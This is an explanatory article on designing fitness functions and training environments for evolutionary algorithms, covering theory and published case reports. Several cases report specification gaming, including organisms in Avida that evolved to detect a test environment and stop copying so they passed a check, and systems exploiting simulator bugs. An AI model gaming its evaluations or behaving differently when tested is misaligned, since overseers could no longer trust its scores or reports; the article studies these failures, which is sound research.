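# Specifying fitness functions and training environments for evolved systems

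## What the designer of an evolutionary algorithm has to specify

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It scores each candidate solution in a population, replaces the lower-scoring ones with altered copies of the higher-scoring ones, and repeats this until a candidate is good enough or time runs out. Candidates can be anything a computer can store and alter, such as a delivery route, the settings of a neural network, a trading strategy or, in genetic programming, a program. The best-known branch, the genetic algorithm, goes back to John Holland's work in the 1970s. In some recent systems, a large language model writes the altered copies.

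People use evolutionary algorithms when they can recognise a good solution but don't know how to build one. The search does much of the design work, but they still have to specify what counts as good, in a form that a machine can check many thousands of times without help, and choose the conditions for testing solutions. Researchers disagree about how hard these two jobs are compared with the rest of the search. The answer matters most for ambitious uses such as evolving general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve a wide range of tasks unlike those a system was selected on.

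### Which parts of the loop carry over

In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke reduce all variants of evolutionary algorithms to one procedure: create random candidates, assign each a fitness value, select some of them by that value, vary the selected ones, and repeat from the scoring step. The designer has to specify a genome, a means of variation, an evaluation and a method of selection before the procedure can run.

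The genome is the stored description that the algorithm copies and alters. For a delivery route, it may be a list of cities in visiting order. Standard encodings include strings of bits, lists of numbers and trees of instructions, but the designer still decides how an encoding maps to solutions of the problem. Variation usually means mutation, which changes a random piece of one genome, and crossover, which splices pieces of two. Software libraries supply both for the standard encodings. Selection is the most reusable part. In tournament selection, for instance, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and breeds from the one with the best score. This code uses only the scores, so it works for both routes and trading strategies.

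For each kind of problem, the designer has to build a new evaluator, the program that runs a candidate and returns its score. An evaluator for delivery routes can't score trading strategies. The evaluator applies a fitness function, the rule that assigns the scores used to select which candidates reproduce. It runs each candidate in a training environment, which is everything the candidate meets during scoring, including test cases, a simulator, opponents, resources and physical surroundings. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, describes the reusable part of the algorithm as a generic "driver" that an engineer can attach to any problem, because only the fitness function depends on what the genome means.

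The review *Beyond black-box optimization* points out that robot experiments share so many features that their fitness function is not purely a black box made by the user. Over time, more of the evolutionary loop has generally come ready-made. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, a language model supplies the variation, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as the fitness function and as the part that the user typically provides. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), users also describe the problem in ordinary language, which helps convey their goal to the model. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function.

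### One scoring rule, different test lists

Sorting makes a good small example, since everybody knows what the right answer is. Suppose someone wants to evolve a program that takes a list of whole numbers and returns them from smallest to largest. O'Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos (2014), in *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution*, tried exactly this. Their evaluator ran each candidate on five lists, counted the pairs of numbers that came out in the right order, and divided by the number of possible pairs. A fully sorted output earns 1 for its list, so a perfect program earns 5 in total. (They subtracted the total from 5 and minimised the result, which comes to the same thing.)

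The fitness function here is the rule about pairs. The training environment is the five lists. To see how much the lists contribute, take two programs that do not sort at all. One leaves its input alone and the other reverses it. If a pair means any two positions in the list, counting through the published lists gives these scores:

| Test list | Leave it alone | Reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 with the first two swapped | 0.98 | 0.02 |
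| 9 down to 0, then 11, 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 14, mostly with neighbours swapped | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 19, in descending runs | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0, 7, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Total out of 5 | 3.45 | 1.55 |

A program that does nothing earns more than two thirds of the marks. If the designer had kept only the first and third lists, it would average 0.94 and look like a near-solution. On the second list alone, a program that reverses the list scores much higher than one that does nothing, and if every test list were in strictly descending order, reversal would score perfectly. The scoring rule is the same in all of these cases, so a score of 0.94 can come from a program that almost sorts or from one that does nothing, depending on the test lists.

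The rule also has a gap that no choice of lists can close, because it checks only order. Wilkerson and Tauritz (2010), in *Outlining a Practitioner's Guide to Fitness Function Design*, specify sorting with two requirements. The output must be in order, and it must be a permutation of the input, with no numbers lost or added. Their score therefore counts the correctly ordered elements and then reduces the result in proportion to the missing ones, so it is halved if half the elements are missing.

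A third bad program ignores its input and writes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on into successive positions. It gets a perfect order-only score on any list. Adding the permutation requirement doesn't catch it on these five lists, because each happens to be a shuffle of the numbers from 0 to one less than its length, so the program's output is correct. Catching it requires both the better rule and a better list, such as one containing 40, 7 and 19. The program could not have appeared in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, because their grammar let candidates fill the output only with values copied from the input. This restriction on the genome excluded a program that the score and the lists would have accepted.

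The same dependence holds in research mathematics. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, concludes that the meaning of an evolved function is inseparable from the test set, the features available to it, the penalties and tie-breakers in the score, and the stopping rule.

### Three ways for a specification to fail

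A search can go wrong in three ways that trace back to the specification, and sorting supplies a case of each.

- *Wrong target*: the best-scoring candidate is not what the designer wanted. When MIT Lincoln Labs ran the program-repair system GenProg on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked only for order, the "repaired" program returned an empty list every time, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report.
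- *No path*: the wanted candidate would score best, but selection on the score does not lead to it. If the evaluator returns 1 for a fully sorted output and 0 for anything else, nearly all early candidates score 0 and the search is, as Wilkerson and Tauritz put it, "basically a random search".
- *Too narrow*: the candidate does what the designer wanted in training and fails outside the training conditions. The program that writes 0, 1, 2, 3 sorts all five training lists correctly and almost no others.

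The empty list is also an *exploit*, a way to score highly without doing what the designer intended. Practitioners have collected many such exploits.

The remedies can conflict. Partial credit fixes the problem of a yes-or-no score, but it lets a program that does nothing get 3.45 out of 5. Extra terms in the score can also make programs less narrow. O'Neill and colleagues report that in Kenneth Kinnear's 1993 sorting experiments, rewarding shorter programs improved their performance on unseen data.

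### Selection without a score

So far, a designer has defined fitness explicitly. In nature no one defines it, and whatever survives and copies itself becomes more common. Lehman and colleagues compare explicit fitness to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals to pair, and contrast it with digital systems where programs compete for memory or processor time and nothing specifies an outcome. Toffoli gives the example of the cheetah. Nobody set the problem of running fast, though the cheetah looks like a solution to it. Stealth or a different metabolism might have served its ancestors equally well, and a breeder who selected for speed from the start would have ruled out those alternatives.

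Avida, a research platform begun in 1993, sits in between. Its candidates are small programs that have to copy themselves. Each genome is a sequence of simple instructions, typically 50 to 1,000 long, drawn by default from a set of 26. To reproduce, a program allocates memory, copies its instructions into it one by one, and splits off the copy. The copying instruction sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the right one, which supplies most of the variation. The world has a fixed number of cells that hold one program each, so once it is full, every new program overwrites an existing one. Programs that copy themselves faster fill more cells, without any outside routine picking parents.

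The experimenter influences evolution through processor time. Each program has a value called merit that sets the speed of its virtual processor, so a program with twice the merit executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Programs can read in random numbers, compute on them and output a result. If the result matches one of the logic functions on the experimenter's list (nine in the default environment), the program's merit goes up. Ofria and Wilke explain that the change takes effect for both parent and offspring when the program divides, and that the environment checks only the output, not how the program computed it.

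Avida-ED, the teaching version of Avida, defines fitness as the rate at which a program acquires energy divided by the cost of an offspring. Suppose a program needs 400 steps to copy itself, and a mutation adds 40 steps that compute a logic function. If the reward for the function doubles the program's merit, its rate of reproduction rises from 1/400 to 2/440, an improvement of about 80 per cent, and the mutation spreads. If the reward is only 5 per cent, the rate falls to 1.05/440 and selection removes the new ability. The experimenter chooses the size of the reward. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* states that performing a function changes the offspring's merit "by a factor set by the experimenter".

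Making the fitness function implicit moves most of the specification out of it and into the training environment. Avida's users still choose the rewarded functions, the rewards, the instruction set, the ancestral program, whether resources run out, and which neighbour a newborn program overwrites. Ofria and Wilke report that evolution goes faster when births replace the oldest neighbour than when they replace a random one, because random replacement kills about half of all programs before they produce any offspring. The list of rewarded functions matters even more. They also report that the hardest function evolved in some of the populations that were rewarded for simpler functions as well, but in none of the populations that lacked those rewards.

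### Where the difficulty might lie

Researchers have argued for decades that specification is often the hard part. Nelson (2003), in *Competitive relative performance and fitness selection for evolutionary robotics*, called the available methods of fitness selection the primary factor limiting the field. Wilkerson and Tauritz call specification a "bottleneck". Toffoli gives the best argument for this view, by asking what it would take to evolve a camera. The fitness function must reward the intermediate steps in a suitable order, or selection has nothing to act on. It must not reward things that look like cameras but take no pictures. And writing it must require much less knowledge than designing the camera, or there is no point in using evolution. A function that meets the first two requirements tends to violate the third. Toffoli grants that a single part, such as a lens, can evolve quickly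 from a simple description of its function, so his argument applies to objects with many interlocking parts. He argues from principle and ran no experiment to support his claim.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve and similar systems can do science only in domains that have evaluators.

The rival view puts the difficulty in representation, variation or computing power. In *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) name the main limitations as the amount of computation required, the setting of parameters such as mutation rates, and the encoding of solutions. They also mention the choice of objective function as a source of trouble, but give it less prominence. Toffoli rejected the computing-power version of this view.

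An evolutionary algorithm can fail because of the instructions it builds programs from, even when its fitness function is adequate. O'Neill and colleagues tried to evolve sorting programs with different sets of instructions, keeping the score and the five lists fixed. With only loops, comparisons and assignments, they never evolved a sorter, although raising the population from 500 to 10,000 improved the scores significantly. After they added a single instruction that swaps two elements, all 100 runs with nested loops succeeded, and one of the solutions they print appeared in generation 10. They don't show a sorter written in the original instructions, so there may be few or no short ones. Langdon notes in a bibliography of genetic programming that Kinnear also found the problem harder with less powerful building blocks.

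Wilkerson and Tauritz found that the choice of fitness function affected success on one fault but not on another. They compared two systems for repairing faulty sorting programs, their own and one by Andrea Arcuri, over 100 runs per fault. On the third fault, their system succeeded in 96 per cent of runs with their fitness function and 43 per cent with most of Arcuri's fitness function. On the fifth, it succeeded in none with either function, while Arcuri's system succeeded in 68 per cent, or 79 per cent with an added penalty on program length. They suspect that the variation operators explain this gap.

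Other cases would support the thesis if changing only the score or the training environment turned failure into success, with the genome, operators and computing budget unchanged. They would also support it if a stronger search raised scores without improving results, because a stronger search for the wrong target only reaches it sooner. Other cases would support the rival view if, as with the swap instruction, a new encoding, a better source of variation or a bigger budget solved the problem while the specification stayed the same.

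This test is less conclusive for no-path failures, because whether a path exists depends on both the score and which candidates can be reached from which others by one mutation, which the designer of the genome decides. Adding a swap instruction and grading the score more finely can both repair the same failure, so success with one does not rule out the other.

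## Theory: when a score can and cannot guide evolution

Whether selection can lead from poor candidates to good ones is partly a mathematical question, and theorists have answered it exactly for some simple cases. The best-known result, the no-free-lunch theorem, can be mistaken for a proof that no search method is worth using.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider all the functions that assign each candidate in a finite set a score from a finite set of possible scores. A search algorithm repeatedly chooses an untried candidate, based on the scores so far, and gets its score. They prove that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all these functions, if every function counts equally. This holds for any number of evaluations and any measure of performance that depends only on the scores obtained, such as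 the best score so far. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the result in terms of counts. For any value k, algorithms A and B achieve performance k after m evaluations on the same number of functions.

Strings of two bits illustrate the reason. There are four such strings, and 16 functions that give each one a score of 0 or 1. Suppose an algorithm tries 00 and gets a 1. Eight of these functions fit that result. The string 01 scores 1 in four of them and 0 in the other four, and the same is true of 10 and 11. The first score therefore gives no information about the others, so no rule for choosing the next string does better on average than any other. For the same reason, as Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), an algorithm that moves towards better scores does no better on average than one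 that moves towards worse ones.

In practice, though, nobody needs an algorithm to do well on average over all functions. Nearly all of them are patternless tables. With 40-bit candidates and yes-or-no scores, writing down a typical function takes about 2^40 bits, or 137 gigabytes, and the fitness functions programmers write are far shorter. But a short description doesn't guarantee that a problem is searchable. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) discusses "needle-in-a-haystack" functions, which give 1 to a single candidate and 0 to all the others. Each takes only a few dozen bits to describe, yet no algorithm beats any other on average over all positions of the needle.

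Algorithms perform equally across a set of functions only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling the same scores among the candidates. The set of needle functions meets this condition, because shuffling the scores only moves the needle. Igel and Toussaint argue that most practical sets of problems don't meet it. Shuffling destroys any tendency for similar candidates to have similar scores, so even a mild cap on how sharply the score can change between neighbours takes a set of problems outside the theorem. Evolutionary algorithms also tend to re-test candidates, which breaks another of the theorem's conditions, as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows.

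A problem may have structure that exempts it from the theorem, but Wolpert and Macready insist that this alone doesn't justify choosing any particular algorithm. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. The usual mutation operators, for example, rely on small changes to a genome mostly making small changes to the score. If that isn't true of a problem, the theorem gives no reason to expect these operators to beat random guessing.

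Wolpert and Macready take the scoring function as fixed and ask which algorithm suits it, so their analysis doesn't settle whether the score or the representation is harder to get right. The designer of an evolutionary algorithm can usually choose the score too, and many different scores have the same best candidate.

### Three scores with the same best candidate

Suppose the candidates are strings of 40 bits and the designer wants the string of 40 ones. The crudest score is 1 for that string and 0 for everything else. There are about 1.1 trillion strings, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. A blind search that never repeats itself needs (2^40 + 1)/2 trials on average, or about 550 billion. At a thousand evaluations a second, that takes 17 years. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, defines a black-box algorithm as one that can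 learn about a problem only by scoring candidates. No such algorithm can beat the blind search if the target could be anywhere, and *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) notes that this covers hill climbers and evolutionary algorithms alike. (A search that happened to start with all ones would finish at once, but only for that one target.)

Now suppose the score is the number of ones in the 40-bit string. The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, keeps a single string. At each step it makes a copy, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/40, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. If s zeros remain, the chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is s × (1/40) × (39/40)^39, which is slightly more than s/(40e), where e is about 2.718. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most 40e/s steps,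 which is about 5 with 20 zeros left and 109 with one left. For strings of n bits, adding up these waits gives e·n·ln n steps to leading order, or about 400 for n = 40. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) works out the smaller terms, which bring the figure to about 331.

The better score cuts the work by a factor of more than a billion, with the same genome and the same mutations. But the example overstates how much a designer can help, because anyone who can write this score already knows the answer, which is the same objection Toffoli made about the camera.

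Partial credit can also lead evolution away from the best solution. One function that does this splits the string into eight blocks of five bits, scores each block by the table below, and adds the scores. *Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering* (2007) uses this function as a test problem.

| Ones in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

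The string of all ones still scores highest, with 40 points, but the string of all zeros scores 32. This is a deceptive objective, a score whose local improvements lead away from the best solution. In a block with up to three ones, the score falls by a point for each one added and rises by a point for each one removed. In a block with four ones, flipping the remaining zero completes the block, but flipping any of the ones also raises the score, so four of the five possible single flips lead away from the solution.

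Algorithms that recombine pieces of several strings also have trouble, because the average scores are misleading. If the other four bits are random, a block with a zero in a given position averages 2 points, and a block with a one there averages 1.375. Even a block with four ones and one random bit averages 2.5, against 3.5 for four zeros and one random bit. According to *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm*, most crossover operators need exponentially many evaluations on traps of this kind, which is as bad as blind search.

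Once a block is all zeros, any change to it lowers its score unless all five bits flip at once. The chance of that is 40^-5, or about 1 in 100 million per step, and about 1 in 250 million if the other 35 bits have to stay as they are. Starting from all zeros, the (1+1) EA needs roughly 675 million steps to convert all eight blocks. A misleading score can be far worse than one that gives no guidance. If one trap covers all 40 bits, escaping from all zeros takes about 40^40 steps, or 10^64, while trying every string would take only 2^40. Hwang and colleagues mention functions with this running time of n^n for n bits.

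The score is only partly to blame for this. An algorithm that knew the blocks could try all 32 settings of each one while leaving the others alone, and it would finish within 256 evaluations, faster than the (1+1) EA does when the score counts ones. In the standard tests the algorithm has to discover the blocks, and systems such as the one in *iBOA* (2008) try to infer them from the strings that score well. Traps therefore give the rival view some support, since better variation can solve them without a change to the score. Another response, novelty search, ignores the score and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Researchers designed trap functions to defeat evolutionary algorithms, as *Efficiency Enhancement of Genetic Algorithms via Building-Block-Wise Fitness Estimation* acknowledges, so their difficulty is not evidence of how often real problems are deceptive.

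### How many tests a program has to pass

A program that is too narrow can pass every test and still fail in use. Under strict conditions, simple probability gives the number of tests that would rule this out.

Suppose someone writes down N candidate programs and only then draws m test cases, independently and at random, from the inputs that the program will face in use. Take a program that fails on more than a fraction ε of those inputs. It passes one test with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m tests with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such bad programs, so the chance that any of them passes every test is less than N × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

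m ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε.

For a million programs, an error rate of 1 per cent and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,700 tests. With 95 per cent confidence, every program that passes them all fails on at most 1 per cent of inputs. A trillion programs would need only about 3,100 tests, but lowering the error rate to 0.1 per cent multiplies the number of tests by ten. Five tests, the number in the sorting experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, would be weak evidence even if the tests were random and a single program had been chosen in advance, because a program that fails on 45 per cent of inputs would have a 5 per cent chance of passing all five.

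Evolution breaks the condition that the candidates are chosen before the tests. It breeds from the programs that did well on the tests, so the later candidates depend on them. If programs can store answers in a table, every mutation that adds the right answer to one of the 1,700 tests raises the score, and selection can build a table that passes them all and fails on everything else. A list of a million programs written in advance would almost certainly not include that table. Evolution may find it after scoring fewer than a million programs, but it is a mistake to use that number as N, because different tests would have led the search to different programs.

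One fix is to count every program the search could have produced. If the genome has 400 bits, N is 2^400 and the formula requires about 28,000 tests. The guarantee then holds however often the tests are reused, essentially because a 400-bit genome cannot store 28,000 unrelated answers. Another fix, which often requires less testing, is to hold some tests back. For one finished program, 300 unused tests are enough to reach the same standard, provided that nobody uses the result to evolve it further. The failure that both fixes address is usually called overfitting, and experimenters have measured it in evolved programs.

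Neither repair helps if conditions change afterwards, because ε is the error rate on inputs like those in the tests. A sorting program that mishandles negative numbers could meet the 1 per cent standard if only one training list in 200 contained any, but it will fail on half of a user's lists if half of them contain negative numbers.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Many evaluators return a noisy score because they use a random sample of tests or a simulator with random events. Suppose 1,000 programs each solve exactly half of all possible inputs, and the evaluator runs each program on its own 100 random tests. The scores will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 66, but it will score only about 50 on new tests. With a million such programs,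 the winner would score about 74.

In most populations the candidates differ, and part of the winner's lead is real. If the true success rates also spread around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the top scorer will score about 73 and have a true rate of about 61. Selection still works, since the winner is better than average, but the score exaggerates the progress by more than 11 points. Noise does more damage when the algorithm stores a lucky score and never repeats the measurement. A program with a true rate of 65 that scores 65 then loses to one with a true rate of 50 that once scored 66.

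More testing reduces the problem. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, implies that about 2,100 tests per program are enough to be 95 per cent sure that all 1,000 scores are within 5 points of their true values. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tests.

### Valiant's definition of what can evolve

In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning and asked which biological mechanisms could evolve with realistic resources. He put the limits on sampling, population and time into a single definition.

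In his model, an organism faces n conditions, each of which either holds (+1) or doesn't (−1). One condition might be that a cell is producing a certain protein. An ideal function f gives the best response, +1 or −1, to every combination x of conditions. The genome encodes a function r, and its performance is the average of f(x) × r(x) over the combinations that the organism meets. This is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong. The probability distribution of the combinations is the training environment.

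In each generation, the genome produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant is tested on a limited random sample of combinations. If some mutants beat the current genome by at least a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. If none does, the process picks from the current genome and the mutants whose performance is within the tolerance of it. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if, for every function in the class and from every starting genome, this process reaches a performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε. The numbers of mutants, samples and generations may grow only polynomially in n and 1/ε, so the process may use n^2 mutants but not 2^n.

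Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond if conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold" can evolve when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Mutations add, remove or swap a condition. If the correct rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3, a genome that always responds is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Adding condition 4, which is irrelevant to the right answer, still lowers the error rate to 1/2, because the genome then responds only half the time. Swapping condition 4 for condition 1 lowers the error rate to 3/8, adding condition 2 lowers it to 1/8, and adding condition 3 lowers it to zero. The irrelevant condition was a stepping stone, an intermediate form from which selection could reach the solution, and it improved the score without a special reward.

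Parity rules cannot evolve in this model. A parity rule responds when an odd number of the conditions in some subset hold, and evolution has to find the subset. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, any two different parity rules agree in exactly half of all cases, even if their subsets differ by a single condition. With 40 conditions there are 2^40 subsets, and a genome that is right about whether to include 39 of the 40 conditions performs no better than one that is wrong about all of them. The search is again for a needle in a haystack, even though the evaluator tests every genome on ordinary cases and grades it on a fine scale.

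A better genome encoding doesn't help. Whatever function a genome computes, the squares of its correlations with all 2^40 parity rules add up to 1, so at most 10,000 of those correlations can be 0.01 or more. A search that tried a million genomes would find a correlation this large for less than 1 per cent of the possible targets. With 100 conditions instead of 40, it would find one for practically none.

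Valiant's proof uses the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns devised for learners that have no access to individual examples. Such a learner can ask only what fraction of examples has some property, and it gets an approximate answer. Selection on an overall score can be simulated with such queries, so anything evolvable in Valiant's sense is also learnable from them, and Kearns had already proved that parity is not learnable this way. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, reports that Vitaly Feldman later showed evolvability to be equivalent to learning from correlational queries, which reveal only how well a proposed function correlates with the right answers.

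Parity is easy to learn from the same cases when the learner sees each one individually. Each case and its correct answer give an equation about which conditions belong to the subset, and slightly more than 40 random cases are normally enough to identify the subset. The overall score discards this information, so Valiant's limit applies only to a search that uses nothing but that score. He notes that engineered evolutionary algorithms may choose mutations by looking at particular inputs, which his model forbids. A system whose language model reads the failed test cases before proposing a change would fall outside Valiant's model for the same reason.

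The result also depends on the training environment. Suppose that exactly one condition holds in each test case, and that the genome is a list of 40 bits marking which conditions belong to the subset. The correct rule then responds exactly when the condition that holds is in the subset. Each case therefore tests one bit, and the score over 40 cases, one for each condition, is the number of correct bits. This is equivalent to counting ones, which the (1+1) EA solves in about 331 steps. Because only the test cases have changed, the different result is clear evidence that specification matters. However, the rule "respond if any condition in the subset holds" would also pass all 40 cases, which are sufficient only because this genome cannot express that rule. If the encoding could express it, the designer would have to add cases in which two conditions in the subset hold at once.

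According to Kanade, Feldman also proved that some ordinary rules cannot evolve if the process has to work in every possible environment. One example is a rule that responds when a weighted sum of the conditions passes a threshold. Valiant suggests that natural evolution gets around such limits by moving through a series of targets, each within reach because of the current environment and what evolved before.

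## Case reports: high scores without the intended result

Most of the mathematical examples use bit strings, and their inventors knew the right answer in advance. Evidence about fitness functions written for practical purposes has to come from experimenters, and for decades much of it was never published. Researchers would fix the fault, rerun the experiment and publish the final version, while news of the fault spread by word of mouth.

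Two groups have collected these anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked for submissions on digital evolution mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 they received, a selection they describe as "greatest hits". The researchers who submitted the chosen anecdotes became co-authors. Some of the 32 are successes, such as valid but unexpected solutions.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, extended the idea to the rest of machine learning. They present 26 anecdotes. The scientists involved recount 16 of these for the first time, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and other public accounts. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether an AI system will misbehave, and keeps to surprises that turned up while researchers were working on something else. Many of its cases involve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical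 reward, so the evolutionary cases below come from the earlier collection and from the experimenters' own papers. (Programs evolved against test cases, and systems in which a language model writes the mutations, have produced exploits of their own.)

### Faults in the score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove the joints. To get them to walk, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further.

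When a rigid 10-metre pole topples, its midpoint moves 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of half a metre per second, and a taller pole does better. Each small increase in height therefore raises the score, whereas walking requires several joints to move in a suitable order. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before scoring began, so that a tall starting pose earned nothing.

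Peter Krčah, using a different simulator, bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Since a motionless tower can't raise its lowest block, he changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some scores then rose nearly tenfold. Krčah watched these creatures and saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head-first, which swung the foot high into the air.

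Lehman and colleagues report no third attempt. A stricter score would take the height of the lowest block at each moment, whichever block that is, and keep the largest value. This score stays at zero unless the whole body leaves the ground. But then all creatures that can't yet jump score zero, so selection can't favor those that are closer to jumping. The stricter score would also have rewarded some of Sims's jumpers, which knocked two corners of their bodies together and set off an error in the collision code that threw them into the air.

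### Regularities in the training environment

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Their networks encountered a series of objects, received a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison, and could change their own connections during their lifetimes. The researchers reassigned which objects were edible in every generation, so each network had to learn this information because it could not inherit it.

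Some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by reversing whatever had happened last time, without identifying any object. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order, without changing the score, because there had been nothing wrong with it.

Charles Ofria's case took longer to fix. He was studying how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates, using Avida, a system in which self-copying programs run faster if they compute certain logic functions. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop evolution from increasing the copying rate. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

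Copying rates stayed constant at first, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved code that detected those numbers and stopped copying, so fast organisms appeared not to reproduce. He changed the test to draw inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment, but rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded functions only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing, and if it passed, its unmutated copies weren't tested, because the system tested only new mutants. Ofria then dropped the separate test, tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment, and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

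### Errors in the simulator

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to a buckyball, which is a hollow carbon cage. An evolutionary algorithm scored arrangements using the physicists' model of the forces between carbon atoms, which they had checked carefully. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why it had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists patched the model to keep atoms apart. The next run again produced excellent scores, but it violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

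In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. An aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs were creating a force too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, like an odometer going past its highest reading, so the simulator recorded no force. Lehman and colleagues don't describe a fix, but they say the experiment led to early ideas about using evolution to find software bugs.

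A shortcut in a simulator can have the same effect as a bug. Nick Cheney's team evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The time steps were then so long that the bottom of a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The force that pushed it back out gave the robot free energy, which it used to move by vibrating. The team raised the minimum body size, added damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

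### Circuits that used the laboratory

Paul Layzell's work with transistors shows how much of the surrounding room can become part of the training environment in a physical experiment, whereas a simulator contains only what its programmers put in. He wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so he wanted to do without one. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues describe his apparatus as a board of about 1,500 programmable switches that could connect components in any combination. Layzell plugged in ten transistors, and a genetic algorithm set the switches.

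In preliminary experiments he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. That left evolution with no path, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore decided to reward the strength of any output, even noise, to get the process started. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score for frequencies above 60 Hz as

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

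Here a is the amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The formula rewards a strong output, a steady frequency (the ratio is 1 if the frequency never changes) and a frequency close to the target. At 60 Hz or below, only amplitude counted. Layzell set this cut-off so that the evaluator wouldn't count the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity as oscillation.

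The evaluator gave each circuit 5 milliseconds to settle, then took 20 readings at 100-microsecond intervals over 2 milliseconds. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But on an oscilloscope, some high-scoring circuits showed weak signals, between 10 and 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequencies.

These non-oscillating circuits had apparently become radios, amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Such a signal could be stable enough over 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, to earn a good score. The copper tracks printed on the board served as an aerial. They were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit sensitive to very faint signals. Bird and Layzell confirmed the sensitivity by bringing a hand close to the circuits. In many of them,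 the output voltage rose and stayed up until the person moved away or was earthed. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell said he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor".

The exploit came from the term Layzell had added to reward intermediate steps. That term rewarded amplification before any circuit oscillated, and the rest of the formula then favoured circuits that amplified a signal of the right kind. Bird and Layzell describe no fix, since they were interested in how new senses evolve and regarded the radio as a discovery. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the fluctuating frequency, but it would also have slowed every evaluation.

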